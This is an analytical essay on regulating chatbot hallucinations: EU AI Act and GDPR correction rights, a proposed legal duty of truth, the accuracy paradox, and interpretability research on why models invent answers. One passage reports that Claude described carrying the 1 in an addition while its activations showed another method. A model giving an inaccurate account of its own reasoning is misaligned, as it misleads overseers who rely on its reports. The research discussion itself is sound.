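The date this right starts is hard to establish. The 2026 amendments postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. According to the guide *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provisions that were not postponed began to apply on 2 August 2026, so formally Article 86 has applied since then. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk, which start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. A school could argue that no grading tool is legally high-risk until then, while a student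 could answer that Annex III already lists such tools by name.

The amended Article 111, published on EUR-Lex, exempts older high-risk systems and covers deployers as well as providers. It will therefore protect schools that use today's grading tools unless the design of those tools changes significantly. On a literal reading, the right is in force but will have almost nothing to apply to before December 2027, and older tools could stay outside it for longer. A court might read the text more generously.

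### No record to correct

If a bank has the wrong birth date for a customer, an employee can correct it in the customer's record. A language model has no such record. It calculates the date using billions of numbers that also shape its other answers. OpenAI can respond to a complaint about a wrong date in several ways, but each differs from correcting a record.

A developer can block a person's name from ChatGPT-style systems' output. Christakis describes classifiers that detect a private person's name in a question and stop the model from answering, and systems that check for an approved removal request before they produce text about someone. Under OpenAI's privacy policy, people can request a correction, but one may not be technically possible, in which case they can ask the company to remove their personal data from ChatGPT's output. Blocking removes true statements about the person along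 with the false one, and it can also affect other people with the same name. The Decoder's *OpenAI introduces personal data removal form as ChatGPT faces criticism* concludes that the form won't solve the problem.

A narrower filter would let the model discuss Schrems but suppress the wrong date. Christakis thinks filters might become able to do this. But a date is easy to filter. The claim about Holmen could reappear as "he killed his children", "he is serving the maximum sentence" or a vague reference to a family tragedy in Trondheim, and the filter would have to catch every version without blocking a true statement about his family.

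noyb asks the authority to make OpenAI fine-tune the model, which means training it further on selected examples until it gives accurate results about Holmen. It also argues that he can't be sure the false story is gone unless OpenAI retrains the entire model. Yet retraining works best when a false document in the training data caused the error, because the developer can leave that document out. Nobody had accused Holmen of murder, so there was probably no such document. The model seems to have combined his real home town and the real number and sex of his children with the pattern of a crime report. Retraining on the same data could produce the same story or a different one. noyb does identify one way in which the story could enter the data: by default, ChatGPT used people's conversations for training.

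The last option is retrieval, in which the system searches for relevant pages and gives them to the model along with the question. This seems to have worked for Holmen. After OpenAI added web search, ChatGPT stopped calling him a murderer, according to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025). OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that the complaint concerned a version of ChatGPT it had since improved with web search. Unlike a name block, retrieval also helps people who never complained. But it doesn't change the underlying model, and it depends on the search finding accurate pages about the right person.

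It is also hard to tell whether any of these repairs has worked. Suppose that after a repair the model still makes the false claim in 5% of conversations. Holmen could ask 20 times and see nothing wrong with probability

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

To be 95% confident that the error rate was below 1%, a person would need about 300 answers in a row without an error, because $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. Even then, they would have tested only one wording of the question, whereas a bank customer can check a corrected record by looking at it once.

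### The model or only its output

Whether a filter is enough to meet OpenAI's obligations depends partly on a dispute over what the GDPR covers. In a discussion paper of July 2024, the Hamburg data-protection authority argued that a language model doesn't contain personal data. According to Christakis, the authority reasoned that training turns text into fragments and numerical relationships that no longer refer to particular people, and that the model then creates new text instead of looking up an entry. On this view, people can't demand that a company correct the model itself, but they keep their rights over the inputs and outputs of a product that uses it, such as ChatGPT.

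Critics reply that "if it comes out, it must be in there". Their best examples are facts widely published online, such as Donald Trump's date of birth, which a model reproduces so reliably that it is hard to deny that it stores the date in some form. noyb also insists that the GDPR applies to internal data as well as data a company shares, and that hiding a false statement from users is therefore not enough. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, took a middle position, saying that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous and that authorities must judge models case by case.

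The critics' argument is strong for memorised facts but weaker for hallucinations. Trump's birth date is probably in the model in a meaningful sense, and Holmen's home town may be too, but his invented murder conviction probably wasn't there before the model generated it. For an invented claim, the output is the obvious thing to regulate, and Hamburg's position still gives Holmen a remedy. Some critics feared that this position would free chatbot providers of responsibility for false output, but Christakis points out that the Hamburg authority explicitly requires providers to honour requests for correction and erasure of outputs. Holmen would lose the power to demand retraining, which might not have helped him anyway.

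In provisional guidance of April 2024, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office made the required accuracy depend on the purpose of the system, which avoids the question of what a model contains. A model that helps game designers invent storylines may attach fictional events to real people, but one that summarises customer complaints must report them accurately. The GDPR supports this approach to some extent, since under Article 5(1)(d) inaccuracy is judged with regard to the purposes of the processing. The approach is hard to apply to a general chatbot, which has no single purpose because people use it both to write fiction and to find out who someone is.

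Providers deal with this partly by warning users that the chatbot can make mistakes. Christakis calls these warnings "explainers" that tell people how the system works. Joakim Söderberg, a lawyer at noyb, answers that a company can't spread false information and then add a small disclaimer that it may not be true. noyb has the better argument in Holmen's case. The only sensible purpose of his question was to get facts about a real person, and a general warning gave readers no more reason to doubt the murders than the name of his home town.

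### Where individual rights run out

Most of the hallucinations described so far fall outside these rights. An imaginary npm package, an invented court case or a wrong end date in a contract between two companies can do damage without being a false statement about an identifiable person. The GDPR gives the programmer or lawyer who relied on such an error no right to a correction.

Even where the rights apply, a person can use them only after finding out about the false statement. The argument that the victim is the best judge of accuracy therefore works only if the victim sees the output. Holmen found the one about him by asking about himself. If a prospective landlord had asked instead, Holmen might have lost a flat without learning why. Olejnik, a researcher who brought an earlier complaint against OpenAI in Poland, objected that he had no way of knowing who had received ChatGPT's statements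 about him.

Article 22 is also limited, because it covers only solely automated decisions and few organisations leave a significant decision entirely to a chatbot. *SCHUFA* extends it to cases where people habitually follow the output, but that habit may be difficult to prove. Gultekin-Várkonyi (2026) argues in *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* that fluent output encourages legal professionals to defer to it, so that human review becomes a formality. She cites a federal judge in New Jersey who withdrew an opinion in July 2025 because it contained invented quotations and misdescribed rulings. Under a rule like Article 22, the losing party would have struggled to argue that the decision was solely automated, since a judge had issued it.

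A successful complaint also barely reduces the overall error rate. If a model gives the wrong birthday for 200,000 people out of a million and 1,000 of them get it corrected, the rate falls from 20% to 19.9%. The cheapest response for the provider is to block those 1,000 names, which does nothing to fix the other 199,000 errors. People also need time and confidence to complain, so the most harmful errors may not be the ones that get corrected.

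The organisation that owes an explanation often lacks the records to give one. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (Piernot and Jankov, 2026) describes decisions that pass through a chain of models, data sources and software belonging to different companies. A business that connects its own software to an AI service often logs the inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the full prompt, the documents retrieved or the settings. Suppose a lender rejects an applicant in spring and the applicant asks why in autumn. If the provider has since replaced the model, the lender can no longer rerun the application on the original model with one fact changed. It can describe its current process, but that isn't the one it applied to the applicant.

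This gap is easier to close than the others. Lenders could make version records and change logs a condition of buying AI services. The records would also help engineers reproduce the error, which is the first step towards fixing its cause.

### Orders that cover the whole system

Supporters of individual rights can reply that one person's complaint may do more than correct one error, because it can put pressure on the provider of a system with hundreds of millions of users. A data-protection authority can restrict a company's processing, order it to comply with the law and fine it up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. In Holmen's case, noyb has asked for a temporary restriction and a fine as well as a correction.

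In March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority temporarily restricted OpenAI's processing of Italians' data, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in the country for about a month. The authority was concerned about inaccuracy, but also about a leak of users' data, the legal basis for training and the protection of children. The episode shows that an authority can act on this scale, but it is weak evidence that one would do so over a complaint about a single false statement.

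The content of an order would matter more than its size. An order to correct Schrems's birthday would improve one answer, while an order to make ChatGPT decline to answer when it lacks good information about a private person would prevent many errors, including errors about people who never complained. noyb's 2024 complaint suggests the second kind of order, since it criticises ChatGPT for giving wrong dates instead of replying that it didn't have the information. The provider could comply with such an order without working out how to edit a model, but ChatGPT would answer fewer questions.

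Delay weakens this reply. Twenty months after Holmen's complaint, OpenAI had long since changed the product that generated the story. An order about that version would achieve little unless it also covered later models.

### How the two kinds of transparency compare

Individual-rights transparency and accountability transparency put information in different hands and lead to different remedies.

| | Accountability transparency | Individual-rights transparency |
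|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Regulators, auditors, business customers or the public | The affected person |
| Trigger | The release of a system or model, an official request or a serious incident | A request or complaint about personal data or a decision |
| Remedy | Fines, lost sales or changes to the whole system | Correction, erasure or an explanation, and sometimes an order covering the whole system |
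| Effect on error rates | Potentially broad, if the information concerns false output and someone acts on it | Tiny for a single correction, and potentially broad for a system-wide order |

Individual complaints and provider testing can support each other. Holmen's complaint revealed a kind of error that an average would hide, and the Irish commission could use a provider's test results to learn whether his case was isolated or one of thousands. An authority that knew the error rate for private individuals could also better judge whether a name block was enough.

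Neither right helps much when a home user gets a wrong drug dose from a chatbot. The user lacks a deployer's right to information and can't demand a correction under the GDPR, because the dose isn't personal data about them.

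## The view that transparency is not enough and providers need a duty of truth

The AI Act gives that home user only a notice that the answer came from an AI. Zihao Li (2023), a legal scholar at the University of Glasgow, argued in *Why the European AI Act transparency obligation is insufficient* that this is too little. Users also need to tell true answers from made-up ones, he said, and a confident tone leads them to trust the made-up ones without checking. He wanted the law to make models remind users to verify answers and show them how. He thought models should refuse to answer medical and legal questions and direct people to authoritative sources.

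Li was writing about a draft of the Act. Lawmakers later added the duties for general-purpose models, the right to an explanation in Article 86 and a right to complain to an authority about breaches of the Act. These additions partly answer his complaint that users could not contest anything. But his main objection still stands, because the notice requirement remains as Article 50, and nothing in the final Act requires a chatbot's ordinary answers to be true or tells users which ones to check.

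### Careless speech

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, propose regulating the output itself. They define "careless speech" as an answer to a question that needs facts, presented so that an average user would reasonably take it as true, whose content has at least one of seven flaws. Even "What is the best way to cook a steak?" counts as such a question, because a good answer depends on real cooking techniques. In the table, the examples about the birthplace, philosophy and Boris Johnson come from the paper, and the others are hypothetical.

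| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| False or invented facts | ChatGPT 3.5 gave the wrong birthplace for one of the paper's lead authors |
| Unrepresentative sources | An overview of philosophy covers only Western theories |
| Missing context | A correct adult drug dose comes without a warning that children need less |
| No sign of uncertainty | A model states a birthday flatly, although it gives a different one each time |
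| No sources | A true claim comes without a reference |
| References not based on the texts cited | A model assembles a reading list from fragments of other lists |
| Inaccurate summary of a source | Bing explained why Boris Johnson had been indicted, which he never was, and linked to a news story that didn't support this |

This definition of careless speech is very broad. Read literally, it covers a model's correct statement that Canberra is the capital of Australia if the model cites no source. Wachter and colleagues made the definition broad deliberately, because they worry less about blatant inventions than about small errors and oversimplifications that only an expert would notice. They also accept that people can reasonably disagree about whether a given output qualifies.

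They expect the harm to build up slowly. They compare it to the Scots-language Wikipedia, most of which came from an American teenager who didn't speak Scots and translated English word by word with a dictionary. The entries made Scots look like English in a funny accent, and few people checked them. Language models could help other enthusiasts write more convincing mistakes, and developers could then train new models on those mistakes. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure how much damage has been done this way.

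### What existing law leaves out

Harm of this kind has no obvious victim, so most laws don't cover it. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects even incorrect statements, and a statement's truth usually matters only when it infringes someone else's rights. Wachter and colleagues found duties to be truthful, but only in particular fields. Advertisers must describe products accurately, researchers must be honest, and archives must keep accurate records. Few of these duties would apply to a company that offers a general chatbot.

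Liability law requires damage that a claimant can identify. When the paper came out, the EU was still negotiating two directives on liability. It has since adopted a new Product Liability Directive, but the European Commission withdrew the proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that false chatbot statements about people need no new legislation, because defamation law already applies whether a mistake comes from a human slip or a carelessly designed machine. That may well be right for someone like Holmen, but defamation law doesn't help the user who was given the wrong drug dose, because that error wasn't a statement about a person.

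### What the duty would require

Wachter and colleagues would require providers of both general-purpose models and specialised products to minimise careless speech and to put truthfulness before persuasiveness, helpfulness and profit. They would have to draw on diverse sources, consult local groups about contentious topics, and report to public institutions and civil society on how they align their models with the truth. *Large Language Models pose a risk to society and need tighter regulation* (University of Oxford, 2024) lists more practical steps, such as disclosing training data and limitations, explaining fine-tuning, and building fact checks and confidence scores into answers.

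The proposal doesn't set an error rate that would breach the duty. A court could treat every false answer as a breach, or it could ask whether the provider took reasonable steps to prevent false answers. The word "minimise" suggests the second approach, as does the paper's procedural view of truth, which concerns how people investigate, justify and debate claims.

The two-answer safeguard reduced both errors and accuracy on SimpleQA. Suppose a provider tests such a safeguard and leaves it off to protect its accuracy score. A disclosure law would require the provider only to publish the score, but a duty of truth would require it to justify the decision, which would be difficult if truthfulness ranks above helpfulness. The duty could therefore weaken the incentive to guess even if nobody changed the benchmarks.

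### The autocomplete precedent

Wachter and colleagues use a German case about Google's search box as their legal starting point. In 2011 the chairman of a food-supplement company sued because Google's autocomplete suggested "fraud" and "Scientology" after his name. He lost twice, but in 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice found in his favour and sent the case back to the lower court.

The court recognized that the suggestions reflected other people's searches, but it held that users still expect the suggestions to have some real connection with the name. It also attributed the suggestions to Google because Google's program had produced them. Both points apply at least as well to chatbots, since someone who asks a factual question has even more reason to expect a true answer.

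The precedent is much narrower than a duty of truth, as Wachter and colleagues acknowledge. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Google did not have to check suggestions in advance, but only to act once someone reported a violation and then prevent further ones. The claim also depended on the damage the suggestions did to a man's reputation. A Munich court went further in May 2026 by holding Google directly liable for false AI summaries, as Vetrugno (2026) explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, but that case also concerned reputation.

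### The accuracy paradox

Some critics of the AI Act doubt that accuracy is the right target at all. Li had already warned in 2023 that users of a more accurate model would be tempted to stop checking it. Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, developed this remark into a theory, and published a revised version as *Accuracy paradox* (2026). Their argument has five steps:

1. Regulators and developers treat higher accuracy as the remedy for hallucination.
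2. Because most answers are right, users come to trust each individual answer.
3. They check less, so they miss more of the errors that remain.
4. Accuracy tests also pass answers that contain no false statement but mislead through emphasis, omission or flattery.
5. Providers under pressure to be accurate favour safe, mainstream answers, which push out minority views and doubt.

Li and colleagues call providers' efforts to improve accuracy necessary but insufficient. But they also claim that these efforts can make existing harms worse, and some arithmetic shows when steps 2 and 3 would do so.

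Suppose users ask $N$ questions, the model gets a share $e$ of them wrong, and users catch a share $c$ of the wrong answers. The number of undetected errors is

$$U = N \cdot e \cdot (1-c)$$

The table uses invented figures for 1,000 questions.

| User and model | Wrong answers | Share caught | Undetected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual user, old model | 200 | 50% | 100 |
| Casual user, much better model | 50 | 10% | 45 |
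| Casual user, slightly better model | 150 | 20% | 120 |
| Careful user, old model | 200 | 95% | 10 |
| Careful user, much better model | 50 | 50% | 25 |

With the much better model, the casual user misses 90% of the errors instead of 50%, but the total still falls from 100 to 45. The total rises only if checking declines faster than accuracy improves:

$$\frac{e_{\text{new}}}{e_{\text{old}}} > \frac{1-c_{\text{old}}}{1-c_{\text{new}}}$$

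Even if the casual user stopped checking altogether, the total could rise only if the new model made more than half as many errors as the old one. For the careful user, it could rise if the new model made more than a twentieth as many errors. The paradox is therefore most dangerous for people who used to check nearly everything, such as a conscientious lawyer who begins to trust a research tool.

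People may also ask a better model more questions. If the casual user asked 3,000 instead of 1,000, undetected errors would rise from 45 to 135. But this user would otherwise have looked for the extra answers elsewhere, and might have found wrong ones there too.

Checking less can also be sensible. When a model is wrong 20% of the time, a user finds one error for every five answers checked. At 0.1%, a rate that Li and colleagues still consider troubling in law and medicine, the user finds one for every thousand. Li and colleagues don't measure how far checking falls as accuracy rises, so they show only that the total could increase.

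### Misleading answers without false statements

Step 4 doesn't depend on how much people check. Li and colleagues describe a user who was talking to ChatGPT about sushi when it recommended a nutrition programme, with a working link. The user suspected advertising, but an OpenAI engineer called it a hallucination. Under either explanation, the recommendation could have passed a test that checked only the product's name, price and link.

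The step is correct, partly because Li and colleagues define hallucination to include flattery and oversimplification, so reducing false statements can't eliminate it. This is a good reason to measure more than accuracy, but it isn't evidence that accuracy causes the other problems.

The evidence for step 5 has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues cite an experiment by Doshi and Hauser with 293 writers, in which stories written with AI help resembled one another more than stories written without it. To show that pressure for accuracy makes output more uniform, researchers would instead have to compare models trained under different amounts of that pressure.

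The paradox is a stronger objection to a simple accuracy target than to the duty Wachter and colleagues propose, because their definition covers missing context and one-sided sources. But those flaws are the hardest for a court to judge.

### Objections to a truth duty

A regulator can check a birthday against an official record, but no record can settle what caused the First World War or how much space an answer should give to a minority view. Wachter and colleagues reply that no single body should decide what is true and that the public should help shape how models handle disputes. Public participation can reveal which views people hold, but not which are correct. Mittelstadt himself warns that companies' restrictions on their models already let a few firms decide what counts as true, and the threat of fines could make those firms more restrictive. Limiting the duty to checkable claims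 would avoid much of this problem but leave out the one-sided accounts that most worry Wachter and colleagues.

A duty of truth may also conflict with freedom of expression. Bhardwaj argues in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots* that free speech belongs to people, not to chatbots. But the EU Charter also protects people's freedom to receive information, so a law that made models avoid controversial subjects would affect readers' rights even if chatbots have none. European courts allow some limits on commercial speech. The EU's Court of Justice, for example, accepted a public health rule that banned marketing wine as "easily digestible". But Wachter and colleagues concede that the slow harm of careless speech doesn't easily fit the public interests that the Court has recognised.

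A strict duty could also make models refuse too much. If a model gets 95 of 100 medical questions right, Li's proposed refusals would prevent five wrong answers and withhold 95 right ones. That might be worthwhile if the errors were deadly and people asked a pharmacist instead, but some would turn to a less reliable website. Refusals can also distort knowledge. Wachter and colleagues note that a model that won't discuss a genocide helps erase it from history. A regulator could reduce this risk by counting unnecessary refusals as well as errors.

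Nobody knows how to remove hallucination from a model that answers a broad range of questions. Wachter and colleagues say that a complete fix would require a complete and widely accepted body of truth to check answers against. A duty never to produce a false statement would therefore amount to a ban on general chatbots. A duty to take reasonable steps is feasible, but regulators would still have to decide how many right answers a provider should give up to avoid one wrong one. For example, it is unclear from the word "minimise" whether Anthropic would have to make Claude Fable 5.2 decline as often as Gemini 4 Carbon.

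### Proving a breach

Under a reasonable-steps duty, one false answer does very little to prove a breach. A model that is wrong 1% of the time gives 10,000 false answers in a million, however careful its provider has been. To prove a breach, an authority would need error rates from a representative sample of questions, along with the provider's internal records of which errors it knew about, which safeguards it tested and why it rejected any of them.

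Without such records, it would have been hard to prove a claim under the withdrawn AI Liability Directive. According to Wachter and colleagues, a claimant would have had to prove that the provider was at fault, that the fault led to the output and that the output caused the damage. But claimants could have demanded evidence only about high-risk systems, and general-purpose models are not classed as high-risk by default. A duty of truth would need a broader right to evidence, or a rule that courts presume a breach when a provider withholds its records. It would also need a public authority to enforce it, because cumulative harm rarely gives any one person enough reason to sue.

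Li and colleagues suggest auditing the provider's organisation, the model and each application built on it. An audit of a legal research tool could test how many planted errors lawyers catch, which would give the value of $c$, something an accuracy score doesn't measure.

Linking a particular fault to a particular answer is harder, because test records don't show why the model failed this time. The claimant would have a much better case if the provider's software had detected signs of falsehood inside the model and let the answer through anyway.

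## The view that reliability comes from reading the model's internal workings

Interpretability researchers look for such signs in a model's activations. Many also want to know how the model arrives at a false answer, so that developers can remove the cause.

People who hold this view start from the fact that nobody writes the rules a language model follows. Training produces those rules, and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes them as "inscrutable to us, the model's developers". A regulator can learn from documentation how often a model fails, but the same failure can have different causes. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Isaac Kauvar describes telling Claude 3.5 Haiku that it was a preschool student and asking for the square root of 27. It answered "I don't know!" and suggested playing with blocks. Without the instruction, it correctly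 gave 3√3. A benchmark would score "I don't know" the same way whether the model was unable to do the mathematics or was able to and declined, but extra training in mathematics would help only if it was unable.

Anyone who reads Kauvar's prompt can guess the cause. Other prompts often contain no clue to the cause, and the model's own explanation may be wrong. For example, Claude said it carried the 1 when it added 36 and 59, but its activations indicated a different method.

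The two-answer safeguard on SimpleQA prevented some errors without requiring knowledge of the computation behind them, but it also lost correct answers. A developer who knew why the model guessed might be able to stop the guessing and keep those answers. Whether this is realistic depends on what developers can establish with the available methods.

### Which words mattered

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model completed it with "Austin". The simplest way to analyse such an answer is input attribution, which measures how much each word of the prompt contributed to it. Atakishiyev and colleagues call this local explainability, because it explains a particular output without describing the model's inner workings.

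One version removes a word, or replaces it with a neutral one, and compares the probability of the answer before and after:

$$A_i = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x_{\setminus i})$$

Here $x$ is the full prompt, $x_{\setminus i}$ is the prompt without word $i$, and $y$ is the answer. In an invented example, "Austin" has a probability of 0.8 with the full prompt, 0.02 without "Dallas" and 0.78 without "Fact". "Dallas" then scores about 3.7 and "Fact" about 0.03. Other versions save time by using calculus to estimate how a tiny change in each word's internal representation would affect the answer.

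A high score means the answer depended on the word, but it doesn't show how the model used it. The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. Low scores can also mislead. If a prompt mentions both Dallas and Houston, removing either may change nothing, even though the model needs at least one of them.

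### What a probe can read

To find out whether Texas played any part, a researcher has to look at the activations. A model processes text in a series of layers. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, and each layer reads the list and adds to it. A linear probe is a small classifier that reads one property from such a list, $h$:

$$P(\text{Texas} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

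The researcher collects activations from prompts about cities inside and outside Texas, labels them, and adjusts the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ until the probe's output fits the labels. The probe multiplies each number in a prompt's activations by its weight, adds up the results and the offset, and turns the total into a probability. A total of 0 gives 50%, and a total of 2 gives 88%.

If the probe also works on cities outside its training examples, the activations contain information about Texas. That doesn't show that the model uses the information.

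In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) studied Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model that anyone can download. Its activations clearly distinguished names it had facts about from names it didn't. Yet when the researchers asked whether it was sure it knew a particular player, film, city or song, it leaned towards "yes" even for the unfamiliar ones. The activations contained the relevant information, but it had too little effect on the answer.

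A filter that blocks suspicious answers can use any signal that tracks falsehood, even one that the model does not use, though experiments are needed to show how well such signals work. But an engineer who wants to change the model's behaviour needs to know which information the model uses. Probes are also limited because they find only the property the researcher thought to look for.

### Finding features without naming them first

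Researchers would like to list the concepts a model represents without having to guess them in advance. Individual neurons, the model's small computing units, were the obvious place to look, but many seemed to respond to several unrelated concepts. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

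A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate the concepts again. It converts the activations $x$ into a much longer list $a(x)$, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then uses this list to rebuild the original activations as $\hat{x}$. Training minimises

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert a(x) \rVert_0$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds a penalty of $\lambda$ for each nonzero entry. Without this penalty, the autoencoder could use thousands of entries at once, and no single entry would have to mean anything. If the penalty is too high, the autoencoder leaves out information that the model needs.

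Each entry is a candidate feature, a direction in the activations that may correspond to a recognisable concept. Researchers read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and label it accordingly, for instance as "Texas". The label is an interpretation and can be too simple. One of the "Texas" features in the Dallas example responds to text about law and government in the state. The autoencoder also never rebuilds the activations perfectly, so the list of features is incomplete.

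### Changing the model's internal state

The model may not use a feature even if the feature has a good label. To find out, researchers change the feature and see whether the output changes.

In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts and copy an internal state from one run into the other. Ferrando and colleagues copied activations from prompts about songs the model knew into prompts about songs it didn't. They measured the effect on logits, the scores a model gives possible next tokens before it converts them into probabilities. If $D$ is the gap between the logits of two possible answers, the share of the original behaviour that the patch restores is

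$$R = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

where "clean" means the run with the known song and "corrupted" the run with the unknown one. If $D$ is 4 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 3 after the patch, then $R$ is 4/5, so the copied state carries most of what made the difference.

Steering adds a chosen direction $d$ to the residual stream, with a strength $\alpha$:

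$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d$$

Lindsey and colleagues used this kind of intervention on the Dallas prompt. They suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features, which they had found by running the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". The model then answered "Sacramento". Since the prompt still contained "Dallas", the change is strong evidence that the model's answer depended on an internal representation of the state.

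A large enough push in almost any direction will disturb a model, so researchers need to compare their results with pushes in random directions. Even a result that holds up against this comparison shows only that a feature can change the answer when someone forces it, not that it normally does. The effect also depends on whether later parts of the model respond to the feature. Goel, Kauvar and Turner report in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) that a feature's downstream connections predict whether steering it will change behaviour.

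### Tracing a whole answer

An attribution graph combines these ideas to map the path from a prompt to an answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure, which has five main steps.

1. Researchers train a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to imitate what the model's neurons compute, and each of its features can contribute to several later layers. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.
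2. They substitute these features for the neurons to get a replacement model. For the prompt they are studying, they add error terms that make its output match the original exactly. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how the model moves information between tokens.
3. They calculate how much each active feature $s$ contributes to each later feature $t$. If $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection, then

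$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

4. They prune the graph. The default settings remove about nine in ten nodes and reduce the behaviour explained by only 20%.
5. They group similar features by hand, and then test the resulting account by intervening in the original model.

A feature becomes active if the total of the contributions it receives, $h_t$, is above its threshold. Suppose a "say Austin" feature receives 1.2 from a "Texas" feature, 0.8 from a "capital" feature, and −0.5 from a third feature. The total is 1.5, so "say Austin" becomes active if its threshold is below 1.5.

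In the real graph for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" activates "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together promote "Austin". But "Dallas" also connects directly to "Austin". Claude 3.5 Haiku therefore seems to have combined two-step reasoning with a shortcut, which would have been hard to guess from the answer or from a list of important words.

### Why Claude 3.5 Haiku invented a paper

Lindsey and colleagues used the same procedure to investigate hallucination. They began with Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they ran the model as a plain text predictor, without the assistant chat format, it completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". As an assistant, it responded that it could find no definitive record of him.

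The graph for the apology contained a group of "can't answer" features. Features that respond to almost any user-assistant conversation directly activated this group, so declining seems to be the default. "Unknown name" features added to the effect. Features related to sport pushed the model to name a sport, but they were too weak to outweigh the others.

When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for familiar names and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model said "Basketball". In this account, the model declines by default, and a familiar name can be enough to make it answer.

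This arrangement goes wrong when the name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. Several of the "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt were active, but more weakly. When the researchers asked about Josh Batson, a member of their team, those features stayed inactive and the model declined to answer.

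The researchers then changed these features in all four cases.

| Question | Normal response | Change to the "known answer" features | New response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Declines | Strengthened | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Suppressed | Sometimes gives an uncertain reply, such as "Hypothetical" |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Declines | Strengthened | Invents an answer |
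| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Names a paper he didn't write | Strongly suppressed | Eventually declines |

The Karpathy result is the most important, because the false answer arose naturally and the researchers could remove it. It also adds to Kalai and colleagues' theory of hallucination, which is about training and scoring, because the "known answer" features suggest why a model that often abstains fails to do so when asked about some people. This may also explain the wrong answers about the title of Kalai's dissertation, since his name is familiar in his field and the title is obscure. But this is only a guess, because Lindsey and colleagues did not trace any of the three models that got the title wrong.

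Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and interesting effects required changes much larger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. The Karpathy answer is also a single natural hallucination, so it can't show how many others have the same cause.

### The same signal in Gemma

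Ferrando and colleagues had already found a similar signal by a different method, which makes the account more credible. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. If a model got at least two facts about something right, they counted it as known, and if it got every fact wrong, they counted it as unknown. They then searched sparse autoencoders for features that separated the two groups, using the score

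$$s_{\text{unknown}} = f_{\text{unknown}} - f_{\text{known}}$$

where each $f$ is the share of prompts in that group on which the feature is active. A feature that is active for 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones scores 0.85. The researchers chose the feature whose worst score across the four categories was highest, so a feature that recognised only basketball players would have lost. The "unknown" feature was active for the invented film "20 Angry Men", and a matching "known" feature was active for the real "12 Angry Men".

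Next they steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions about unknown things in each category. Adding the "unknown" direction made the model decline almost every time. With that direction added, it also declined to say where LeBron James was born, although it normally answered "Akron, Ohio". Without steering, the model declined to answer a question about a made-up player, Wilson Brown. With the "known" direction added, it called him a professional baseball player born on 1 August 1994.

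The two effects were not equally strong. The "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly overall, so the Wilson Brown answer is an example of what could happen and not the typical result. Removing the "unknown" direction worked better. The researchers edited the model's weights so that no part of it could write in that direction:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - W d^{\top} d$$

Refusals then fell sharply, which suggests that the unaltered model depends on this direction when it refuses. The researchers also steered with ten random features for comparison. Results for the larger Gemma 2 9B and for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B were similar but weaker.

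The "unknown" direction seems to do more than trigger an apology, because it also reduced the attention that later parts of the model gave to the name, including the parts that normally retrieve facts about it. This would help explain why steering could make the model unable to answer questions even about a famous player.

### From a mechanism to a repair

Neither study made a model more reliable overall. The researchers could make a model decline more questions or invent more answers, but a model that also declines questions it could have answered, such as those about LeBron James, makes fewer errors and gives fewer correct answers.

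A real repair would make the model answer only when it has the relevant fact stored, rather than whenever it recognizes the name. Claude 3.5 Haiku should say what field Karpathy works in but decline to name one of his papers unless it has a title stored. Developers could try to train this by asking about obscure details of famous people and rewarding the model for declining when it would otherwise be wrong. They could use the mechanism to choose the questions, then check after training whether the "known answer" features had stopped responding to the name alone. But they could also have learned that such questions were needed from ordinary tests, by noticing that errors were common for famous names. To show that interpretability adds something, researchers would need to compare a repair based on the internal mechanism with one based on test results.

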